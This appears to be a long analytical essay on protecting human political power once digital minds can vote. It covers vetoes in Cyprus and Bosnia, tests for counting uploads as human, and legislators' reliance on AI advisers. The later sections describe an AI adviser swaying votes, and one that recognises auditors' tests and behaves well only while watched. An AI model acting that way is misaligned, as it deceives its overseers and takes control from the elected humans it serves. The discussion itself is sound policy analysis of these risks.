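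By both sides' accounts, the quarrel was not really about tax. Makarios complained in his document that the Turkish Cypriot members had no objection to the tax provisions themselves. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the votes were a protest against the government's failure to carry out the constitution, which promised Turkish Cypriots separate town councils and 30 per cent of public service jobs. Greek Cypriots saw a small group cutting off revenue over unrelated demands, but Turkish Cypriots had few other ways to make the government keep its promises.

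The law on town councils expired at the end of 1962. Greek Cypriot ministers put the towns under government boards, while the Turkish Cypriot chamber passed its own law to keep its councils. The Supreme Constitutional Court had one judge from each community and a neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff. The court struck down both measures in April 1963. Forsthoff resigned soon after, and without a president the court could not decide the next dispute.

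On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional changes. They would have abolished the separate majorities and the vetoes of the president and vice-president, merged the town councils, and reduced the Turkish Cypriot share of public jobs to match their share of the population. In return, the vice-president would have stood in for the president during the president's absences. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* says that the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, reportedly agreed to consider the changes, but Turkey rejected them.

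Fighting began in Nicosia, the capital, on 21 December. Over the following months hundreds of people died, and about 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled their homes. The Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending the house. Greek Cypriots say the members withdrew, while Turkish Cypriots say they were forced out.

In 1964 the remaining members passed a law that merged the country's two highest courts. It had neither Turkish Cypriot votes nor the vice-president's signature, and Turkish Cypriot defendants in a criminal case argued that it was invalid. In *Attorney General v Ibrahim* (1964), the new Supreme Court upheld the law that had created it. The judges reasoned that the state had to keep functioning even though its constitution had become unworkable. This "doctrine of necessity" applied only if the need was imperative and unavoidable, no other remedy existed, the measure was proportionate, and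 it lasted no longer than the emergency.

The emergency has lasted more than sixty years. A coup backed by the military government in Greece led Turkey to invade in 1974, and the island has been divided since. Greek Cypriots still legislate alone under the doctrine. In 1985 they enlarged the house to 80 seats and reserved 24 for Turkish Cypriots, the same 30 per cent as before, but those seats remain empty.

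The vetoes may not have been the main cause of the breakdown. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and both communities had armed groups. Still, the case suggests that a walkout by human members could be dangerous. A digital majority could argue that government had to continue without them, and judges who depended on that government might agree.

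### Bosnia: vital interests and a court

The 1995 peace agreement that ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina gave the country a second chamber, the House of Peoples, with five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Citizens outside these groups cannot sit in it, and some have challenged this restriction in court. Every law must pass both this chamber and the directly elected lower house.

According to the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina, at least three of a group's five delegates can declare a proposed decision destructive to that group's vital interest. The decision then needs a majority of the voting delegates from each of the three groups. The constitution does not list which interests are vital. If most of another group's delegates dispute the claim, a commission with one member from each group has five days to settle it. If the commission fails, the Constitutional Court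 reviews the claim urgently.

Delegates used this veto only four times in one eleven-year period. Lijphart might see this as the restraint he predicted, but politicians also had an easier way to block laws. Two-thirds of the members from either of the country's two largely self-governing regions can block a law permanently, and no court reviews their reasons.

A dispute in 2013 shows how the court can limit the veto. The old law on personal identity numbers had lapsed, so newborns could not get them, and the delay in replacing the law led to large protests in Sarajevo. The BiH Dayton Project reports that Bosniak delegates nevertheless blocked a replacement because they objected to how hurriedly ministers had adopted it. In September the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina ruled that the veto did not apply, because fast-tracking a bill was not a "decision" in the constitutional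 sense.

Such cases draw judges into politics. The court's own *Unblocking the Parliamentary Assembly* describes the work as atypical for a constitutional court because it is so close to legislating. Bieber (2012), in *Reforming the House of Peoples*, criticises the chamber for having the same legislative powers as the lower house, which needlessly gives politicians a second place to block a law. Bosnia's politicians have also been able to fall back on the High Representative, an international official who oversees the peace agreement and who, from 1997, could impose laws that they failed to pass.

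### Why some vetoes lasted

The table applies each country's threshold to an assembly with 100 human and 200 digital members.

| Rule | Members needed to use the veto | Way out of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium's alarm bell | 75 humans | Cabinet mediation, then an ordinary vote |
| Northern Ireland's petition | 100 members of either kind to trigger it, then 61 humans to block the bill | The UK Parliament can legislate |
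| Cyprus's separate majorities | 50 humans | None within the legislature |
| Bosnia's vital-interest veto | 51 humans | A commission, then the court |

A low threshold doesn't by itself explain the failure in Cyprus. Cyprus had the lowest threshold, and its veto applied automatically, but Bosnia's threshold is almost as low and its veto has survived for three decades.

The number of subjects explains even less, because Cyprus required separate majorities on only three, while Bosnia's veto isn't limited to listed subjects. The Cypriot list was dangerous because it included laws that expired. Blocking a new tax usually leaves the old one in place, but in Cyprus it left the government without a valid income tax. A rule that kept the previous year's taxes in force until both communities agreed on new ones would have made the veto less damaging, but it would also have taken away the Turkish Cypriots'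 best means of enforcing their other rights.

Cyprus's lack of a way to break deadlocks probably mattered too. Belgium and Bosnia have procedures that end in a decision, whereas Cyprus lost its neutral judge just as the dispute was getting worse. Outside guarantors helped when they could pass laws, as in Northern Ireland and Bosnia. Cyprus's guarantors could consult one another or intervene, but they could not pass a budget, and Greece and Turkey each favoured one side. Belgium has managed without a guarantor. Humans might have trouble finding a guarantor, since other countries could also have digital majorities.

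Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Belgium was rich and had not recently fought a civil war, while Bosnia had foreign troops to keep the peace. Survival is also a weak test of success, since a bad veto may last only because its holders refuse to give it up.

### Three safeguards and four bills

Suppose the example polity has 990 million digital voters, and the members of each group, digital and human, all vote together. Under a fixed share, humans hold 100 of the 300 seats and bills need a simple majority, so humans have too few seats to block a bill. Under a chamber veto, a separate 100-member human house can reject any bill, and the first house cannot override the rejection. Under a concurrent majority, humans again hold 100 of 300 seats, but every bill needs a majority of the human votes and a majority of the digital votes.

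| Bill | Fixed share | Chamber veto | Concurrent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| New land tax | Passes, 200 to 100 | Fails in the human house | Fails without human votes |
| Renewal of the human income | Fails, and payments stop | Fails in the first house, and payments stop | Fails without digital votes, and payments stop |
| Transfer of electricity to computing | Passes, 200 to 100 | Fails in the human house | Fails without human votes |
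| Repeal of the safeguard | Passes, 200 to 100 | Fails if the veto covers repeal | Fails if the rule covers repeal |

Suppose landowners pay an annual tax of 2 per cent of their land's value, and demand from data centres has raised the price of an ordinary house plot from $100,000 to $2 million. The plot's owner would owe $40,000 a year, so a human living on a stipend of $12,000 would have to sell. A veto limited to laws that single out humans would not cover this tax, because it applies equally to everyone. A veto over all laws could block the tax only if it was new. If it had been passed when the plot was worth $100,000, the annual charge would have risen from $2,000 to $40,000 without any vote.

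None of the safeguards protects a human income that lapses unless the legislature renews it. Under a concurrent majority, the digital members also have a veto, and they can end the payments by withholding their votes. Human members could retaliate by blocking the budget until the payments resumed, much as the Turkish Cypriots did with taxes. That might succeed if digital ministers needed the budget urgently, but it could also persuade them to govern without human consent. If the income renewed automatically, either kind of veto could protect it, but a fixed share of seats could not.

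The vetoes can stop the electricity transfer if it comes as a bill, but not if ministers order it under existing powers. One possible remedy is a cabinet divided equally between humans and digital minds, as Belgium's is between Dutch and French speakers. Human ministers would then have half the votes and could refuse to approve the order.

The outcome also depends on how united the human members are. Suppose the bill promises cheap power to towns represented by 40 of the 100 human members, and those 40 support it. The other 60 can still defeat it in a human house or under a simple concurrent majority. Under Northern Ireland's test it would pass, with 240 votes in total and exactly 40 per cent of the human members.

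A fixed share of seats cannot prevent its own repeal, and the two vetoes can prevent theirs only if the constitution applies them to repeal. Cyprus never lawfully repealed its requirement for separate majorities, but the requirement stopped operating once the Turkish Cypriot members were no longer there and the court had accepted laws passed in their absence.

The chamber veto and the concurrent majority produce the same result in every row, but they would work differently in daily politics. Members of a human house could choose their own speaker, run their own committees and decide which bills to debate. In a shared assembly, the digital majority would probably control the agenda and could keep human proposals from reaching a vote.

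A concurrent majority would be easier to offer as a fair bargain, though. Five million digital voters would be a third of the electorate and could elect 100 of the 300 members, but under a simple majority the 200 human members could outvote those 100 on everything. A concurrent majority would protect the digital members years before humans needed the same protection from them.

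## Who counts as human: uploads and augmented people

Every safeguard for humans depends on a membership test, a rule for deciding who is human. A human-only chamber needs one for its members, a separate roll for its voters, and a concurrent majority for counting votes. No country has had to write such a rule, because nobody seriously disputes which of today's voters are human. Uploads and people with artificial brain parts would create such disputes, and countries would then need a rule to settle them.

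If 10 million humans had 100 guaranteed seats alongside 990 million digital voters, a vote on the human roll would count about fifty times as much as a digital one, so digital voters would have a reason to try to pass the test for joining it. A digital party that couldn't abolish the human seats could try to get its supporters onto the human roll instead. If slightly more than 1 per cent of digital voters succeeded, they would outnumber the humans on the roll.

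### Six possible tests

A birth test admits anyone born to a human mother. Most countries already issue birth certificates, and later changes to a person's brain would not affect the result. But the test would exclude children from artificial wombs, if those ever work, even when both parents are human. An upload could argue that it passes because it remembers a human childhood and considers itself the person who was born. Someone who wanted more votes could pay surrogate mothers to have children, though the children would take eighteen years to reach voting age.

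A test that requires a living biological brain excludes uploads, whatever they remember. A doctor could check with a scan, but few people would welcome a medical examination as a condition of voting. The cutoff is also hard to set. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of a patient's failing brain with artificial parts each month, and the law requires at least half of a voter's brain to be biological. The patient loses the vote in the fifty-first month, after an operation no different from the previous fifty. Some people with dementia might refuse the treatment so that they can keep their vote.

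Lowering the share of a brain that must be biological for its owner to count as human would invite abuse, since a digital mind could qualify by attaching a little living brain tissue to its hardware. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, imagines a consciousness that arises from a network of organic and inorganic parts in different places, perhaps even in several human bodies. Measuring how much of one brain is biological would not settle whether such a being is human.

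Defining humans by descent includes more people. Anyone with human ancestors qualifies, including children from artificial wombs, and officials can check family records or DNA. But Blodgett-Ford points out that if technology can change a person's ancestry, for instance by altering genes before birth, ancestry may be too artificial a distinction to decide who votes. For uploads, it is also unclear whether copying counts as descent. If it does, one upload could have millions of qualifying descendants within a year.

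The state could instead close the roll to new names on a set date, perhaps the day before digital minds first get the vote. Officials would only have to look up a name, so attackers would need to forge or steal an old entry. But nobody born after that date could ever join. After about a century nearly all the biological members would be dead, and if uploads had kept their entries, the human chamber would represent almost only uploads.

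Letting members pass their status to their children would solve this, but it would bring back the problems of descent. It would also resemble the "grandfather clauses" that some US states adopted after the Civil War. Blodgett-Ford explains that these states tried to keep Black citizens from voting by requiring voters to pass literacy tests or meet other demanding conditions, while exempting the descendants of men who could vote before 1867.

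Death complicates any test based on registration. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes the United Nations' definition of legal identity, which normally begins when an authority registers a birth and ends when it issues a death certificate. On that definition, an upload whose body has died has lost its legal identity. A legislature would have to decide whether the upload could keep its original registration.

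Self-declaration is the easiest test to administer. It admits anyone who claims to be human, so people with unusual bodies do not have to prove anything. It works only if few people have a reason to lie, and digital voters would have a strong one. The law could punish false declarations, but a court would then need another test to decide which ones were false.

Under the last test, existing members decide whom to accept. They might welcome a neighbour who uploaded after a car crash and reject a copy that an advertising firm made last week, a distinction that is hard to write into law. But a party with a narrow majority on the human roll could admit two million uploads who support it, or reject applicants who might vote against it. Acceptance also can't be the only test, because the first members have to be chosen some other way.

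### Five cases

The table shows the result of each test in five cases, assuming that the first three people were adults when the roll closed, that a death certificate cancels an entry, and that the brain test requires half of the brain to be biological. The humans grown to order came from artificial wombs after the roll closed.

| Test | Person with a brain implant | Person whose brain is gradually replaced | Upload whose body has died | Second copy of that upload | Humans grown to order in large numbers |
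|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human birth | In | In | Disputed | Disputed | Out |
| Living biological brain | In | In until less than half is biological | Out | Out | In |
| Human descent | In | In | In if copying counts as descent | In if copying counts as descent | In |
| Registration before a set date | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Self-declaration | In | In | In | In | In |
| Acceptance by members | Probably in | Probably in | Members decide | Members decide | Members decide |

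A person with an implant is easy to classify as human, but if the implant ran an AI adviser, whose judgement the person's vote reflected would be a separate question.

The upload and its second copy are much harder to tell apart because they have the same memories, ancestry and mental structure. Only the existing members could easily accept one and reject the other. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. To admit the first upload but not a million copies, a constitution would need a separate rule on the number of copies.

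Humans grown to order pass both the brain test and the descent test, so requiring voters to be biological humans wouldn't prevent someone from manufacturing an electorate. If a company grew 500,000 people a year, ten years of production would add 5 million voters, a third of the human roll if the other 10 million stayed constant. The birth test would exclude them, but it would also exclude every other child from an artificial womb. Limiting what the company may do would be fairer than taking the vote from people who didn't choose how they began.

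### Swamping inside the protected chamber

Suppose the constitution counts uploads as human and gives each one a full vote. If 1,000 people upload and each makes a million copies, about a billion uploads join 10 million biological humans on the human electoral roll. The uploads then make up 99 per cent of the roll and, under proportional representation, elect 99 of the 100 human seats. The guarantee stops digital voters outside the roll from taking those seats, but it doesn't stop uploads on the roll from gaining seats by copying themselves.

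Allowing one vote for each original person would prevent people from gaining votes by copying themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of an AI might share some rights and responsibilities, and they note that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did. If uploads were treated the same way, an upload could take over its original's vote when the body died, and a second copy would have to share that vote.

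A copy that had lived separately for a long time might object to sharing a vote, but it could have a full vote on the digital roll instead, where one more voter among 990 million would make little difference. Anyone who could afford enough copies could still gain voting power on that roll, but copying would no longer threaten the human seats.

Uploads could still slowly come to dominate the human roll. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million biological voters die each year and the same number come of age. If everyone who dies becomes an upload and keeps a single vote, there will be 5 million uploads after fifty years, a third of the roll. After a century there will be 10 million, or half.

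Even if nobody cheats, a human-only chamber that counts uploads as human might stop protecting the people who most need it. An upload doesn't need food or medicine, and it might prefer cheap electricity to a higher stipend. If the seats are meant to protect people with bodies, the constitution could give uploads a small number of their own, perhaps 10 of the 100. But if the seats were a promise to the people who agreed to share power, those people could fairly expect to keep full votes after uploading.

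### Equal moral status, different political rules

Two principles make it harder to exclude uploads. Shulman and Bostrom take them from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both principles concern two beings that function identically and have the same conscious experiences.

- Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, the two have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of.
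- Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist.

A faithful upload would therefore have the same moral status as the person it came from, and so would the second copy. A human from an artificial womb would have the same status as one born in the usual way. The brain test sorts people by what they are made of, and the birth and descent tests sort them by origin. Anyone who accepts the two principles can't defend these tests by claiming that uploads matter less.

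The principles apply to uploads only if uploads are conscious in the same way as humans. Bostrom and Shulman think sufficiently accurate uploads would be, and that uploading can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. Philosophers such as John Searle disagree, arguing that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. Election officials could hardly settle that dispute when registering voters.

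Even if uploads have equal moral status, the law doesn't have to treat them identically. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a younger patient may have a better claim to a life-saving treatment than an older one who would benefit less, though both matter equally. They add that parents can owe special duties to their children, that promises create obligations, and that there may be strong practical reasons for different legal rules.

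Uploads don't need food, and this difference could justify reserving some seats for people who do. But Shulman and Bostrom say that the general argument for treating unfamiliar minds differently does not apply to minds very similar to human ones, such as uploads. Physical needs are a narrower reason for reserving seats, and they matter more for decisions about food supplies than for decisions about, say, criminal law.

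A state's promise of permanent representation to existing humans might even favour uploads. If people can survive by uploading, excluding uploads would break that promise to those who had uploaded.

The strongest reason to have different rules for uploads is that they are easy to copy, but that supports a limit on copies, not a ban on uploads, because the first upload of someone who has died takes that person's place and adds no voters.

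### From blood fractions to descent in New Zealand

New Zealand has already changed its electoral test for who counts as Māori. Until 1975, the law sorted people by their fraction of Māori ancestry. People who were more than half Māori belonged on the Māori roll, those who were less than half belonged on the European roll, and only those who were exactly half could choose. Since then, the law has counted any descendant of a Māori person as Māori for electoral purposes and let all of them choose their roll.

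Under the old rule, intermarriage shrank the group eligible for the Māori roll, because the child of a half-Māori parent and a European was a quarter Māori and could not join. Under the new rule, that child and all of the child's descendants qualify, so intermarriage enlarges the group.

A test based on how much of a brain is biological would work like New Zealand's old fraction rule. As artificial brain parts became common, the human roll would shrink, even if the people leaving it felt as human as ever. Counting anyone who began life as a biological human would avoid this, as the descent rule did in New Zealand. But an upload could be copied a million times in a year, so this test would also need a limit on copies, which New Zealand has never needed.

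New Zealand can rely on voters' own declarations of Māori descent partly because voters gain little by lying. If votes on a human roll carried much more weight than other votes, far more people would be tempted to lie about being human.

### The candidates Bosnia shut out

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people declare for themselves whether they are Bosniak, Croat or Serb, and this determines who may sit in the second chamber, the House of Peoples, or the three-member presidency. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), this continued the practice of the former Yugoslavia, where nobody had to speak a particular language, follow a particular religion or be accepted by the group. A candidate's declaration covers one election cycle. Candidates may refuse to make one, but they then cannot hold the reserved offices.

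Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had both held prominent public positions. Neither wanted to declare himself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb, so the law placed them among the "Others". *The Strasbourg Court on the Dayton Constitution* notes that this category also includes anyone else who makes no declaration, such as a child of parents from two of the main groups. A person with a half-artificial brain might likewise not want to register as either human or digital.

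The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the exclusion had originally served to restore peace after a brutal war. But the court required a very strong justification for treating people differently because of their ethnicity, and it no longer found one. By 2009 the former enemies had merged their armed forces, and there were other ways to share power that did not exclude the other ethnic communities. The government argued that the two men could still stand for the lower house, but the court ruled in their favor. An upload with a seat in the first house could make the same complaint about being excluded from a human-only chamber.

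The judgment did not forbid reserved seats. The Court said Bosnia need not abandon power-sharing altogether and that governments may treat groups differently to correct real inequalities. It also gave weight to the House of Peoples' power to block any law. In 2006 the Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutions, had considered a plan to limit that house mainly to protecting the three groups' vital interests. The commission thought excluding the Others might then be justified. A human-only chamber might therefore be easier to defend in court if it could veto only a short list of measures.

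Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser in Sarajevo, challenged the same system as a voter, complaining that its ethnic and residence rules stopped him from voting for the candidates who best represented his views. A panel of seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, six to one, in 2023. But in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), the Court's Grand Chamber, a larger panel, declared the case inadmissible. It found that he had criticised the electoral system in general without showing that the rules harmed him personally. It also found that he had abused the right to apply to the Court, partly by making unsupported accusations against its then president.

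Strasbourg Observers (2025) notes that Sejdić and Finci wanted to stand for office, while Kovačević mainly wanted a wider choice of candidates. A digital voter who wanted to help elect the human chamber would be in a position closer to Kovačević's. The Grand Chamber never decided whether the rules were fair to voters, so its decision gives humans only limited reassurance.

The case also showed that self-declaration can be awkward to verify. Sarajevo City Council's website had listed Kovačević, a former councillor, as a Croat. In June 2024 he sent the Court a printout in which that field was blank, but the council later said it had removed the entry six days earlier at his request. The Grand Chamber treated the printout as deceptive. Kovačević maintained that his ethnicity was irrelevant. A human roll would need a permanent record of changes, since a similar edit could decide whether someone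 may vote.

Legal commentators disagreed about what the decision meant. Before the Court published its full reasons, Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025) warned that the decision was likely to "overrule" the Court's earlier judgments. A reply on the same blog, *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025), objected that this overlooked why the case was inadmissible. The published reasons support the reply, because they distinguish the 2009 judgment rather than reject it.

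By June 2025, Bosnia still had not carried out the 2009 judgment in favor of the excluded candidates, or several later ones like it. Changing the constitution requires both chambers' approval, so the House of Peoples would have to vote to open its own seats to others. Uploads could face the same obstacle if they won in court but the human chamber had to approve the change.

### Who decides the disputed cases

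A majority that controls the definition of "human" could take over the human seats without abolishing any of them. Suppose the constitution guarantees humans 100 seats, and a digital government defines a human as any mind formed by human culture. AI systems trained on human writing would qualify. If 990 million digital voters joined the human roll this way, they could elect 99 of the 100 human members.

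A narrower definition of "human" could also help the majority. If 4 million of the 10 million human voters had brain implants, a law excluding them would remove 40 per cent of the human electorate. Blodgett-Ford expects people in power to deny the vote to anyone whose enhancements make them seem alien or inferior. One precedent is the Dred Scott case of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from enslaved people could not be citizens. Unenhanced people might also lose the vote once enhancements became normal.

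Human members shouldn't control the definition alone either, since they would be choosing their own voters. It would be safer to put the definition in the constitution and require separate human and digital majorities to change it. The human majority would have to come from people who qualified under the old definition. Otherwise, new voters could approve their own admission.

An independent tribunal could then decide individual cases. If it had equal numbers of human and digital judges, it would need someone to break ties. On Bosnia's Constitutional Court, regional legislatures choose six of the nine judges, and the president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses the other three. Outsiders could likewise choose the tribunal's tie-breaking judges, though both sides would have to trust them.

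The tribunal would also need rules for undecided cases. People already on the human roll could keep their votes unless it ruled against them, while new kinds of applicants would have to wait for a ruling before voting. Otherwise a government could keep a million humans from voting by challenging their status the week before an election, or ten million uploads could apply at once and vote before anyone had examined their claims.

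A yearly limit on uploads joining the roll would give the tribunal time to work. In the earlier example, a limit of 100,000 would leave room for everyone who uploaded at death. But a manufacturer's copies might crowd these people out if they could compete for the same places, so the tribunal would still have to establish which person each upload came from.

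## Human legislators who depend on AI

Even if a tribunal confirmed that all 100 members of a human-only chamber were human, AI could still decide how they vote. If every member asked the same AI adviser about each bill and followed its answer, whoever controlled the adviser would control the chamber's veto. Influence over a few members might be enough. If 60 members opposed a bill, an adviser that persuaded 11 of them to switch would get it passed 51 to 49.

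Legislators already rely on staff, party leaders and lobbyists, but those people are human and need food, water and medicine too. An AI adviser might serve a company or a digital party with quite different interests.

### From searching to promising

| How members use AI | What members still do | How AI could change their votes |
|---|---|---|
| To search and summarise | Form a view and vote | By omitting or playing down some facts |
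| To draft bills and amendments | Choose the aim and check the text | Through wording that members overlook |
| To recommend votes | Accept or reject each recommendation | By being right so often that members stop checking |
| To decide votes, by prior promise | Cast the vote | Completely, while members keep the promise |

Even summaries can influence a vote. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, warns that an AI system used in government inevitably sorts and frames information through countless small decisions that no politician supervises. If a summary of a 300-page water bill left out a clause on farm wells, members might not know there was anything to object to.

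In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillor who proposed it revealed this only after it became law.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which AI systems can't yet stand for office, so they advise human politicians instead, and the economy improves. The politicians all but promise to rubber-stamp their AI's advice. Victor Miller made a similar promise in a real election in 2024, when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would let a chatbot make his decisions. He won about 3 per cent of the vote.

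It is hard to prevent human legislators from promising to obey an AI. Germany's constitution says that members of its parliament are not bound by orders or instructions, so a court there would not enforce such a promise, but the member could still choose to keep it.

### What governments have announced, and what they use

Rules on legislators' use of AI have changed quickly. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in March 2024. In September 2025, the House announced that it would start providing Copilot to members and staff.

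The United Arab Emirates has announced some of the most ambitious plans for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an AI system to track the effects of laws and recommend changes, and predicted that lawmaking would become up to 70 per cent faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a later white paper described AI working within parameters that humans set to draft laws for review.

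In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the cabinet also approved a way of issuing decisions with support from AI agents.

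These announcements don't show how often ministers follow the advice. On 20 November 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general said the government was working on its system for "legislative intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), so the 70 per cent figure is still a forecast. The UAE is also a poor guide to an elected chamber because nobody elects its cabinet and its Federal National Council can only advise on laws.

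Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has had less to do than its title suggests. It began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal (Semini, 2025). That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it a ministerial title and a role in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. A year later the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026). In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) considers the announcement close to public relations and understands that the government will buy a different system for procurement.

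Diella's speech to parliament was a pre-recorded video, and DW notes that people may write its scripts. Humans may therefore make the decisions that Diella presents, whereas legislators in a human chamber that depended on AI would present decisions the AI had made.

In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected an opposition request to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. But it said AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court regarded Diella as a tool without legal personality. It also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system whose data might be compromised, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. This reasoning would not stop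 legislators from depending on AI, because a member who copies an AI's recommendation is still legally the one casting the vote.

Albania has also announced 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, due by the end of 2026. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault says they would brief members on proceedings they missed and suggest responses during debates. Rama's party won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025, so the assistants may be only for its members.

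Current uses are more modest. Since 2023 the government has run projects that use AI to translate and consolidate legislation faster, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). In September 2026 Rama said that legal departments in the administration were testing AI modules, according to the Bulgarian news report *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The table shows how far each group of humans moved participants' opinions, compared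 with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's extra effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional canvassers.

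AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

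The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

People can also follow advice that comes with no argument. In a 2023 experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, along with advice written by ChatGPT. The advice changed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80 per cent said it had not affected them. Landes, Francis and Everett concluded in a 2026 study that people defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly.

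None of these experiments shows how legislators would vote over several years. The participants in the persuasion experiments were online volunteers talking to strangers, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Legislators have parties, colleagues who argue the other side and voters who may punish them. Legislators may also know more about the issues, and AI's advantage over humans was smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

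A legislator, however, might consult the same adviser every day for a four-year term. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the persuasive effect. A trusted adviser might not need to persuade, because a busy legislator could simply accept its recommendation.

### Why dependence is harder to test than membership

Officials can check whether someone meets a legal definition of "human", even if the definition is contested. To test whether a member depends on AI, they would have to know how the member would have voted without its advice.

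Voting records can't show how much a legislator depends on an AI adviser. Two members could each follow their adviser's recommendation on 95 of 100 bills, even if one studies every bill before asking for advice and changes her mind only twice after hearing it, while the other never reads a bill.

The chamber could test the adviser's influence by withholding it from a randomly chosen half of its members for a few dozen bills and comparing how the two halves voted. A consistent difference would suggest that the adviser affected votes, but it wouldn't show whether the advice misled members or helped them understand the bills. Members without the adviser could also ask another AI on their phones.

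### The cost of a ban

Banning members from using AI would be the simplest rule, but it could leave them unable to read every bill. If the digital majority's house passed 10,000 bills a year, averaging 20,000 words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 13,300 hours to read them all, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The 100 human members could divide the reading. Each would then read for about 133 hours a year, which is manageable, but would have to trust colleagues' judgement on 99 per cent of the bills. Understanding a bill is also much harder than reading it, especially if fast digital minds wrote it about technology they designed. Without AI help, human members might approve harmful bills they didn't understand or reject useful ones out of caution.

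### Rules for advisers

Disclosure takes little effort, but it may do little for the member who receives the advice. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure could be more useful to everyone else. If members had to name their advisers, journalists could find out that 70 of the 100 used the same company's product.

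The chamber could instead choose and pay for its own AI adviser. Auditors could give the adviser pairs of bills that differed only in whether they favoured humans or digital minds, then check whether it described the drawbacks of both equally fully. But a capable adviser might recognise the test and behave well only while auditors were watching. The auditors would also need the skills to monitor it, and Brojka considers public bodies generally weak in this area.

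Members would also have to trust the people running the adviser. ABC Color reports that Albanian prosecutors accuse officials at the agency that manages Diella of rigging tenders, though nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella to do it. Human members would therefore need the power to switch off their adviser, and enough practice working without it to make that realistic.

Using AI advisers from several companies would make it harder for one supplier to control the chamber. But the nine language models in Kohli's study made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes, so three advisers might all overlook the same clause. Members could still use disagreements between advisers to decide which bills to read closely.

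Members could also debate in closed sessions without AI, after reading its briefings. This would give them time to question claims that had arrived too quickly to check. It might help, since AI lost its advantage when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies, but nobody has tested this in a legislature. Members would still bring in whatever they had come to believe before the session, and voters would need a published record to judge what they said.

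Choosing members by lot would remove election campaigns, and with them the chance to help friendly candidates win. No one could know in advance which of 10 million people to influence. But members chosen this way would probably know less about legislation and might rely more on advisers. They also couldn't resign and stand again to show that voters supported the chamber's veto.

Limits on gifts and campaign support would deal with the most direct forms of influence. They would have to cover software and computing power as well as money, because a free AI adviser could be worth a great deal to a member. A company could get around the limits by offering the same service cheaply to the whole public, which would hardly count as a gift to any one member.

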